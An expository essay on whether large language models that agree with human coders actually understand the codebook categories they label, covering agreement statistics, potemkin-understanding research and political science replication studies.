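# Do language models that match human annotators understand the categories they label?

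## Labelling texts with language models

Text annotation, also called coding or labelling, means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed set of categories. Political scientists annotate news reports to count protests, and internet companies annotate posts as toxic or acceptable. For decades people did this by hand, or labelled a few thousand texts and trained a statistical classifier to imitate them. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. On many tasks the models' labels now agree with human labels about as well as two people's labels agree with each other. This agreement may mean that a model understands the category, or it may have a simpler explanation. The answer depends partly on what annotators have to do and on how researchers measure agreement.

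### Codebooks and coders

A word search can show whether a news report mentions Lahore, but not whether it describes a riot, because that depends on what counts as a riot. A category like this, which a theory defines and an annotator has to infer from the text, is called a construct, and the document that specifies it is called a codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, divide a codebook entry into a label, a short definition, clarifications of what belongs and what doesn't, and examples of both.

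A dataset on political violence in Pakistan defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent, and excludes clashes in which either group is a state force. When a mob beats up police officers who have raided a gambling den, the correct label is therefore "violent political demonstration". Few people would guess that from the word "riot", which is why the project needed a codebook.

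Most people who apply codebooks are expert coders or crowd workers. Expert coders are researchers or assistants trained by the project. Crowd workers do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), usually with written instructions and no further training. They cost less than expert coders, but the quality of their work varies more. Projects often use both, with trained coders carefully labelling a small set of texts and crowd workers labelling a much larger one. Researchers then use the trained coders' labels as reference labels, also called gold labels, to score other annotators, including models.

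### How a model produces a label

To label a text with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the instructions and the text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares the next step to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes or no. Logistic regression multiplies a handful of chosen predictors by weights and turns the sum into a probability. A language model computes thousands of numerical features from the prompt, weights them separately for every word or word fragment it could produce next, and turns the results into probabilities. If "protest" is the most probable continuation, it becomes the label. Researchers can interpret the weights in a logistic regression, but they cannot interpret a model's billions of parameters in the same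 way, so the label doesn't indicate which features of the text produced it.

Prompts differ in how much information they give the model. The simplest prompts list only the category names, while more detailed ones add definitions or even the whole codebook. A "few-shot" prompt also includes some texts with their correct labels, and a "zero-shot" prompt includes no labelled examples. Even when the prompt is zero-shot, the model may have been trained on labelled examples of the same task.

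### Measuring agreement

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of texts on which the model's label equals the reference label. It misleads when a category is rare. Suppose the reference labels mark 100 of 1,000 news reports as describing a protest, and a model applies the label "protest" to 120 reports, 80 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, but a program that never used the label "protest" would score 90%. The model's precision, the share of its "protest" labels that are right, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the protest reports that it found, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73, and is high only if both are high.

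Chance-corrected measures deal with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that two annotators would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two coders who label 100 texts and agree on 90 of them. Each uses the common label 90 times and the rare label 10 times. Only one table fits those numbers:

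| | Coder B: common label | Coder B: rare label |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: common label | 85 | 5 |
| Coder A: rare label | 5 | 5 |

By chance, both coders would choose the common label on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of texts and the rare one on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows that the problem is the rare label, which coder B gave to only five of the ten texts that coder A gave it to. If both coders had used each label half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

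Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels, and it can be used with more than two coders and with missing labels. For the table above, alpha is about 0.45. Low alpha despite high agreement also occurs in real studies. In four of the datasets that people relabelled for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts while alpha stayed below 0.45.

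All of these numbers compare one set of labels with another. Between annotators, they measure reliability, which is how consistently different annotators give the same text the same label. Labels can be reliable without being valid, which means measuring the category that the codebook defines. For example, annotators who all mark every text "irrelevant" agree perfectly, but their labels don't separate the texts that fit the category from those that don't.

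Fang and colleagues had a model score the specificity of students' study goals from 0 to 2, using a prompt that named the quality and the scale but left out the scoring rubric. On ten conversations, the model matched the expert score three times and scored exactly one point too high the other seven, giving an alpha of 0.22. Random errors would have gone in both directions. In its written rationale for one of the inflated scores, the model praised the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the rubric covered only specificity. With a revised prompt, alpha reached 0.89, but Fang and colleagues warn that tuning a prompt on the same texts used to evaluate it makes the result look too good.

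### One word, two definitions

The usual terms for this gap come from Adcock and Collier (2001). *Measurement Validity* distinguishes the background concept, which is all the meanings a word such as "democracy" carries, from the systematized concept, which is the specific formulation a researcher adopts for a study. A measure is valid if its scores capture the systematized concept. Whether that formulation is sensible is a legitimate but separate question. For example, no one can judge whether Mexico before 2000 deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy without knowing which formulation of democracy the score is for.

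In annotation, the codebook states the systematized concept. A language model, however, has already learned associations with the category name in training, before any definition appears in the prompt. We call these associations the model's prior concept.

Halterman and Keith use "protest" to show how much the difference can matter. The Crowd Counting Consortium records political gatherings in the United States and uses "protest" as shorthand for all of them. Its *Coding Guidelines 2.0*, in force from 2021 to 2024, cover events that voice a grievance against a political target and events "expressing support of" one. Election rallies count if they are free and open to the public.

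CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) is a scheme for coding news reports. Its developers built it to study third-party mediation, according to Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* page. It has a protest category, but under a usage note in the 2007 codebook, which Parus Analytics hosts, coders should put civilian action undertaken as a symbol of support in a different category, possibly diplomatic cooperation, which includes the code "Praise or endorse".

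Now imagine a report that several hundred people gathered in a public park in Ohio to cheer a senator, with no demands and no complaints. Under the Consortium's guidelines it belongs in the protest data. Under CAMEO it is not a protest. Both labels are correct, each for its own codebook. (The absence of demands matters, because a rally that calls for a change of policy is a protest under CAMEO too.)

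A model that labels the rally "protest" whichever codebook is in the prompt would be right under one codebook and wrong under the other. Its score on ordinary marches against a government would not reveal this problem, because both codebooks count those marches as protests. One may call the rally a diagnostic item, a text on which two rival explanations of a model's success predict different labels. A random test set may contain very few such items.

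### The claim that models match annotators

The claim that language models can match human annotators became popular in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) used ChatGPT to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. They gave ChatGPT and MTurk workers the same codebook instructions that they had written for their research assistants. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, what its topic was and what stance it took on a US internet law. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

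"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the trained assistants, measured only on texts where two assistants had agreed, so the score left out the texts that divided them. The study also reported that ChatGPT agreed with itself on 97% of texts when the researchers turned down its randomness, compared with 79% for pairs of trained assistants and 56% for pairs of crowd workers. This comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because two runs of one model are more like one person reading a text twice than like two people reading it.

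To check for memorisation, Gilardi and colleagues collected new tweets from January 2023. ChatGPT's accuracy at judging relevance was 59% on these, compared with 70% on similar tweets from 2020 and 2021. (Random guessing would get 50%.) They attributed the lower accuracy to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt offered no example, and concluded that memorisation was not a major issue. They may well be right, but partial memorisation of the older tweets would also produce a drop, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

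A month later, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) added experts to the comparison. The task was to guess the party of the US senator who wrote each of 500 tweets, half from each party, posted in the two months before the 2020 election. GPT-4 beat every individual crowd worker, the combined answer of ten workers per tweet, and two political scientists, neither of whom specialised in American politics. One tweet praised an unnamed friend, neighbour and mother who might soon sit on the highest court. GPT-4 labelled the tweet Republican, as did seven of the ten workers. When it was asked for its reasons, its explanation identified the woman as Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's nominee.

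Unlike most other designs, this one doesn't depend on annotators for the reference label, because a senator's party is a matter of record. But for the same reason, it reveals little about whether a model understands a construct. The model had to guess a fact about the author, and it could legitimately use any clue. It took a verse from the Psalms as a sign of a Republican, for example, as did most of the crowd workers. The tweets had also been public for more than two years, so the model may have seen them in training. Törnberg noted that the model's explanations sounded plausible but that nobody knew what process produced its answers.

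Others disagreed early. *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023) compared ChatGPT and several open models with conventional trained classifiers on simple yes-or-no questions about tweets from US news media. The classifiers consistently did better, and the language models' performance varied considerably between tasks. But in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues found that models reproduced expert labels on Spanish news articles better than outsourced coders did, especially on tasks that required understanding context.

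By 2026 the models are much better, but the evidence is still uneven. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 models on 1,000 short posts about academic research, and the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99% of the time. But the posts were synthetic, and the reference labels came from three stronger models. Haman kept a post only if all three agreed and then checked the labels personally, so the figure describes clear cases. Haman's review of earlier work also found that models have done poorly in some areas, including languages with little training text and the coding of ethnographic material. But on ordinary political science categories, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

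### Five explanations of a match

A model's labels could match the reference labels on a test for several reasons. There may be item contamination, where the training data contained the test texts, their labels, or close paraphrases of either. There may be task overlap, where the model trained on other examples of the same kind of labelling task, though not on the test items. The model's prior concept may happen to fit the researcher's definition, so that it would produce the right labels even without the definition in the prompt. The model may rely on surface cues, which are words, topics or tones that often accompany a category without defining it. It may also use a memory shortcut, which is a remembered fact about a named person or event that the text doesn't state. Finally, the match may come from definition adherence, where the model applies the definition in the prompt even if it departs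 from the prior concept.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model on the same test. For instance, training on many protest datasets could have given a model a prior concept close to the researcher's. The explanation can also vary from text to text. A model might label the easy reports in a protest dataset from words like "marched" and "chanted", but apply the codebook to the rally for the senator.

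## What understanding a category would mean

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) lists several accounts, including knowing what an outcome depends on, seeing how facts connect, and having a cluster of abilities. The last is the most useful for annotation, because researchers can test for abilities. On this account, an annotator understands a category to the extent that it can label texts it hasn't seen before, including unusual ones; base its labels on the features in the definition; change its labels when the definition changes; and recognise when a text doesn't settle which label applies.

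The Pakistani dataset's definition of a riot excludes clashes with a state force. An annotator who understands this definition can label a mass brawl between two wedding parties, even if no example in the codebook involved a wedding. If someone edits the gambling-den report so that the mob attacks a large rival gang instead of the police, the annotator should change the label to "riot", but changing only the city's name should make no difference. If the codebook no longer excluded state forces, the annotator should label the original report a riot. Given a one-line report that a clash in Lahore injured five people, the annotator should answer "can't tell", because the report leaves out who fought.

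These abilities come in degrees, and a model can have some without the others. A model whose prior concept happens to fit the researcher's definition may label new texts well and rely on the right features, but fail when the definition changes. This is why some experiments swap the definitions in the prompt. An annotator who may only answer yes or no cannot show that they recognise unsettled cases, so testing that ability requires instructions that allow other answers.

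### Three coders with the same score

Imagine that three people label the same 100 news reports for riots, and each gets 92 right.

Ruth has seen the answer key and remembers most of it. She lacks all four abilities. She has to guess the label of any new report, and if someone edits a report she recognises, she gives the old label. Her answers don't change when the codebook changes or when a report is vague. But she may also have memorised the definition word for word.

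Tom labels a report "riot" if it contains "mob", "stones" or "clash" and doesn't contain "police". He can label new reports, at least ordinary ones, but he lacks the other three abilities. When two villages fight and the police arrive an hour later to take statements, he decides that it wasn't a riot. He can't use a new definition until someone turns it into a new list of words. He never answers "can't tell", because the words are either in the report or not.

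Nadia checks who fought and whether they were violent. Her eight mistakes are slips, mostly made on long reports late in the day. She has all four abilities, and she follows a revised codebook if she gets one. But when a colleague asks her to write the definition from memory, she leaves out the exclusion of state forces, which she has applied correctly all week.

Ruth would do better than Nadia on a written exam about the codebook, so being able to state a definition is poor evidence of being able to use it. Something like Nadia's case also occurs in language models. Queloz and Beckmann describe research that traced how a version of Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying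 the one.

The same example complicates the contrast between Nadia and Tom. Each pathway alone is a crude shortcut, but the combination is reliable. Queloz and Beckmann therefore warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding just because part of its method is a crude heuristic. Tom's problem is that nothing else in his method makes up for the weaknesses of his word list.

### Meaning outside the text

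Some people think understanding requires much more than this. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they took to be the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, retell their thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. The octopus can't find a coconut, because it knows only which other words go with "coconut".

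Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning doesn't generally depend on pointing at things. "Justice" and "wit" have no object to point at. A treaty remains valid if the paper burns, and people would accept a glass postage stamp although they have never seen one. On this view, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks something, such as knowledge of what a coconut looks like, but deny that it has no meanings at all.

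Another reply is that models may inherit reference from the people whose language they use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, address the worry that a model's sentences might be no more meaningful than figures that ants happen to trace in sand. Their answer, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, is that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that models may refer in much the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that human text is not just meaningless marks, since people wrote it while dealing with the world. The field remains divided, and in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

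We don't need to answer this question for annotation, because the codebook and the news report are both text. The octopus might not recognise a riot on the beach, but it could perhaps work out that a report of a mob beating police officers falls under the exclusion. Someone who has seen a dozen riots might still ignore the codebook. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes the similar point that a model may have access to a text's meaning and still take its label from something that merely correlates with the construct. If a lack of experience outside text leads a model to misread reports, we should see wrong labels on those reports.

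### From human tests to models

People often infer understanding from a test score, and the inference goes roughly like this:

1. People who pass a well-designed test of a category understand the category.
2. The model passed the test.
3. So the model understands the category.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. It would follow if anything that passed the test had to understand the category, but that is a much stronger claim.

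The premise about people is reasonable because people who misunderstand a category tend to make consistent mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Researchers rely on this when they test new assistants on a practice set before trusting them to label thousands of texts. They don't need to worry much that an assistant has memorised thousands of labels.

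Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this argument in mathematical form. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S for which the following is true:

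if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets the keystone questions right has the right interpretation everywhere. A model might hold an interpretation outside F_h that matches f\* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built. They show that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. It would be enough for people to be capable of every misreading that a model is capable of, but a model that has memorised a benchmark, as Ruth memorised the key, fails even this weaker condition.

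A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the premise isn't quite true of people either, because students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they memorised. This is a good objection to relying entirely on a definition as evidence of understanding. But it doesn't justify the inference for models, because it weakens the first premise.

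### The potemkin rate

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to find out how common the problem is. The tests covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts by classifying examples, generating new ones, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

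The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, counting only concepts the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers doubled the share, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
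| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme needs the first and third lines to rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, it correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

The LessWrong post fairly criticizes the presentation because doubling inflates the numbers, but it then halves all three columns, although only the classification figures had been doubled. The actual failure rate for generating and editing was 40%.

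A bigger problem is that a wrong answer needn't come from a misunderstanding. Under the formal definition, one mistake on any text makes f differ from f\*, so Nadia's eight slips would count against her. The study also tested whether a longer keystone, with some classification questions added to the definition, would identify models that understood, and found only modest gains. But to meet the study's standard, a model had to answer ten further questions correctly, and an annotator who is right 95% of the time gets ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

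Some tasks were also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would get this wrong without pencil and paper. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task that counted towards their rates. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks weren't too hard, and they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they chose those examples to make this point, and they didn't give the tasks to people, so it's hard to say how much of the 40% is specific to models. Even the LessWrong critic doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time.

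In the part of the study closest to annotation, seven models judged whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases. One writer was a 19-year-old who worried that he wasn't good enough for his girlfriend, who kept her phone hidden from him. Three psychologists judged whether he showed "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people act from selfish motives, and the majority view became the reference label. The models got between 31% and 41% of the bias judgements wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only one that reasons at length before answering, got 41% of them wrong but only 9% of the game-theory classifications. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because two of the three psychologists could settle a doubtful case.

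Unlike the potemkin study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people. It uses visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another, apply it to a new grid, and state it. OpenAI's o3, working from text descriptions with programming tools, solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the human rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and picked the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

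The comparison is imperfect because the people saw pictures while the models read numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. The puzzles are also very different from news reports. Still, the result is direct evidence that people and models can get similar scores for different reasons.

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and no published study appears to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on current ones. Their potemkin rate is therefore unknown, and could be much lower. The nearest recent evidence is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which found that models could tell when someone used a term in the wrong context but couldn't reliably judge whether a definition was correct, and sometimes rejected correct ones.

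### Whether understanding is the right question

Many researchers who use language models would say that it doesn't matter whether a model understands the categories, just as it doesn't matter whether a thermometer understands heat. They would argue that a political scientist needs the labels to be right, whether or not the model understood the codebook.

This view is largely correct for a fixed collection of texts. A researcher with 100,000 news reports can have experts label a random 1,000 of them. If the model gets 95% of the sample right, it will get about 95% of the rest right, whether it works like Nadia or like Tom. Mancoridis and colleagues accept this.

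The guarantee holds only while new texts resemble the sample, and most projects eventually move on to another year, another country or a revised codebook. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model's record on similar patients would help, but which patients count as similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. To decide whether to trust the answer, the doctor needs to know what the model's success depends on.

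They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. When the researchers swapped in an actor with the opposite association, the classification often flipped. A random sample of the same reviews wouldn't have revealed the problem, but a new set of films might have.

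Pita takes the measurement view and is agnostic about what happens inside a model, but finds agreement with human coders insufficient because an instrument may be "theory-naive", reaching its labels without testing what the construct requires. Checking for this is close to asking whether the model relies on the features in the definition. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who try to do without the concept of understanding always reintroduce it under another name once they distinguish trustworthy pattern-matching from the rest. A researcher who dislikes the word can still test for the four abilities without using it.

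A model that fails such a test may still have something like understanding. Queloz and Beckmann point out that GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot its own mistake, so it had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when writing the poem. They cite another study in which models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Wrong labels are useless to a researcher whatever their cause, but a model that has the ability and doesn't use it may need only more room to reason before it answers, while one that lacks the ability needs more training.

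## What agreement with human coders shows

The best evidence that models can stand in for human coders comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who in 2026 repeated part of the coding for 14 published political science studies. They asked whether a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Most earlier comparisons treated one set of human labels as correct, so any difference counted as the model's error.

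### Fourteen studies coded again

The researchers took one category and 100 random texts from each study. The categories included negative campaigning in messages from a laboratory election, fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions, and the "art of rulership" in medieval books of advice for kings. Most of the studies had no published codebook, so the researchers wrote short ones based on the articles, each with a definition of about ten words and equally brief rules for clear and borderline cases.

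Thirteen models then labelled the texts. They ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model released in 2024, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks. They didn't discuss hard cases, because discussion would have given them guidance the models lacked.

| | Alpha among the three coders | Alpha between models and coders |
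|---|---|---|
| Seven categories with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven categories with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, which did worse. For the other twelve models, agreement with human coders was about as high as agreement between the coders, and it was lower for categories where the coders agreed less with each other.

In the second row, the models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other. This can happen even if the models didn't read the texts better, because individual coders have quirks, and an annotator without those quirks can agree with each coder more than the coders agree with each other. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the coders' majority vote instead of with individual coders, alpha rose by 0.08 on average.

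The human benchmark is also low in places. The coders' alpha for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches was −0.02, no better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have done better.

They also looked at where the disagreements occurred by setting aside one coder at a time and dividing the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the higher-agreement studies, the models matched the coder set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they disagreed. In the lower-agreement studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

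The models disagreed with each other more on texts that also divided the human coders. The researchers measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no label is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree, 0.26 when two of thirteen dissent, and 0.5 when they split evenly. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and about 0.24 on texts where they weren't.

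Some of these texts are hard for specialists too. Five political scientists who work on climate security or the World Bank labelled 20 texts from their own field. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% of the time on the rest.

### A rare category and a clearer codebook

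Nakamura and colleagues included one study because they expected it to be difficult for models. The task is to label speeches to the United Nations for climate securitization, which means presenting climate change as a threat to international security. The term is probably rare in training data, and scholars of international relations find it hard to define.

The three coders reached an alpha of 0.43 on the 100 speeches. On a subset of 20, the models' alpha with the coders averaged 0.36, while crowd workers' was 0.02. So the models applied the category much better than untrained people did. But the codebook called it "climate security", and someone could guess much of what that means without reading a definition. A rare category with a misleading name would be a harder test.

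In one of the contested speeches, the delegate from the Maldives described climate change as a threat to the survival of the country's people. The codebook lists existential harm without a security claim as a borderline case but doesn't specify which label to give, so even an annotator who understood the codebook perfectly would have to guess.

The crowd workers came from a larger comparison, in which 165 workers each labelled 20 texts from one of 14 studies. Their alpha with the three coders averaged 0.20 across the studies, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models' alpha was higher in 11 of the studies. These numbers are low partly because the researchers chose half of the texts for being contested.

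Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook to test whether unclear instructions had caused the disagreement. The texts were records of advice to US presidents during Cold War crises, and the category was political information about an adversary. With clearer definitions and a rule for mixed cases, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model did worse than before, perhaps because they had trouble with the longer instructions.

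This is some evidence that the better models use the codebook, but it's weaker than it looks because the clearer rules also made the coders more consistent with each other. A model that ignored the new rules and repeated its old labels could have agreed with the coders more often because the coders' labels contained less noise.

### What new labels rule out

No model could have memorised the three coders' labels, because the labels didn't exist when the developers trained the models. That makes it much harder to explain the result by the method of Ruth, the imaginary coder who had seen the answer key. But the models' training data may have included the texts, since UN speeches and party manifestos have been public for years, and for a few of the studies it may also have included the original researchers' labels.

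In a follow-up test with less protection against prior exposure to the data, Nakamura and colleagues took 100 reports from the Pakistani violence data and used the detailed codebook, which sorts events into 12 categories, including riots. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, while the three coders averaged 0.46. The result is impressive, but the dataset dates from 2015, and familiarity with it could have helped the models.

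Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent" and see little reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. Their data support this fairly well for ordinary political science categories. But Tom and Nadia, the other two imaginary coders, could also be observationally equivalent, even though he used a word list and she used the definition.

### Equal agreement from different methods

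Suppose there are 100 texts and a category with a surface cue, such as the word "marched" for protests. The cue and the definition give the same label on 90 of the texts and opposite labels on the other 10. One annotator always follows the cue. Another follows the definition but makes random errors on 10% of the texts.

| | Correct on the 90 texts where cue and definition coincide | Correct on the 10 texts where they diverge | Total correct |
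|---|---|---|---|
| Cue follower | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Definition follower | 81 | 9 | 90 |

The model that follows the cue and the model that follows the definition have the same overall accuracy, but on texts where the cue and the definition give different labels, the first scores 0% and the second 90%. Ten such texts are enough to tell them apart, because the second model would have about a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten wrong.

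Comparing a model with several people, as Nakamura and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. Two definition followers who slip independently give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of texts. The cue follower also agrees with a definition follower on 82% of texts: 81 of the 90 ordinary ones, plus the one diverging text on which the definition follower slips. In this example, a model that ignores the definition agrees with coders who follow it as often as those coders agree with each other.

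The toy case doesn't reproduce the finding that models and people have trouble with the same texts, because its errors are random. But models that follow cues could produce that pattern too. The Maldives speech contains words about threat and survival, but nothing about conflict or the Security Council. Thirteen models that relied on such words, and gave them slightly different weights, would disagree about how to label it. People disagree because the codebook doesn't make clear which label applies.

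Texts on which people agree but a cue suggests a different label would be more informative. When two of the coders agreed, the models differed from the third on 11 to 19% of texts. A cue may have misled the models on some of those texts, but on others the third coder probably disagreed with the other two.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

People and models can also agree because they make the same mistake. This is invisible in most annotation studies because the reference labels come from people, so a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. To detect it, a researcher needs an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text.

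In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of 964 four-minute speed dates between students, recorded in 2007. After the event, the students said whom they wanted to exchange contact details with, and 23% of the pairs matched. GPT-4 read each transcript and rated the chance of a match from 1 to 9. Four people did the same for 500 of the transcripts, and another group of judges watched the videos.

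GPT-4's ratings correlated with actual matches at only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human judges who read transcripts did about as well (0.13), and those who watched the videos did better (0.31). GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings than with actual matches, at 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the question and whether the judges had seen the video.

If real signs of a match were the only thing GPT-4's ratings and the transcript readers' ratings had in common, the two should have correlated at about 0.12 × 0.13, or 0.02. They evidently shared something else, and positive language is a good candidate. Transcripts with more words like "good" and "love" got higher ratings from GPT-4 (a correlation of 0.28) and from people (0.19), but such words barely correlated with actual matches (0.05).

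Pita attributes the agreement to a "shared folk theory" of attraction. For example, Pita says both GPT-4 and people treated words like "not" and "never" as bad signs, although these words weakly predicted a match. The evidence for this is weak for people, since the correlation between such words and their ratings was only −0.06, compared with −0.29 for GPT-4. Positive language is a better example.

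The study's task also differs from annotation. The raters had no codebook, and they were predicting an event that depended partly on things no transcript contains, such as looks. GPT-4 and the judges may have agreed partly because both detected real attraction that didn't lead to a match. Both predicted the daters' own ratings of the date more accurately than they predicted matches. Still, the study shows that a model can agree with people considerably more than either agrees with the facts.

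### Rituals that people could read and models could not

In the political science studies, ambiguity seems to explain much of the disagreement between models and people. It explains less in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on descriptions of 567 rituals from 73 cultures. The models labeled 115 features, such as whether people danced or suffered psychological discomfort. The best model's F1 against an expert's labels averaged about 0.41.

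Two expert coders independently labelled each text for six more features, all kinds of synchronised behaviour such as singing in unison. The average kappa was 0.573 between the two coders and 0.233 between two models.

That comparison is unfair to the better models. Llama 3.2, a very small model, labelled almost every feature as present. Perplexity's Sonar never received the texts and had to search the web using the ritual's name and source. Without these two, the remaining ten pairs of models averaged about 0.42, and the best pair reached 0.60. On average, the better models still agreed with each other less than the coders did.

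The results for single features are more informative. Goodall and colleagues compare the coders' kappa with the models' F1, which are different measures, but their data also allow a comparison in F1 alone:

| | F1 between the two coders | Best model's F1 against the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Singing in unison | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing in unison | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Chanting in unison | 0.56 | 0.60 |

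The best model did as well as a person on chanting, where the coders often disagreed. Every model did noticeably worse on singing, even though the coders found those texts clear. Ambiguity can't explain that gap, so at least some of the models' disagreement with the coders was model error.

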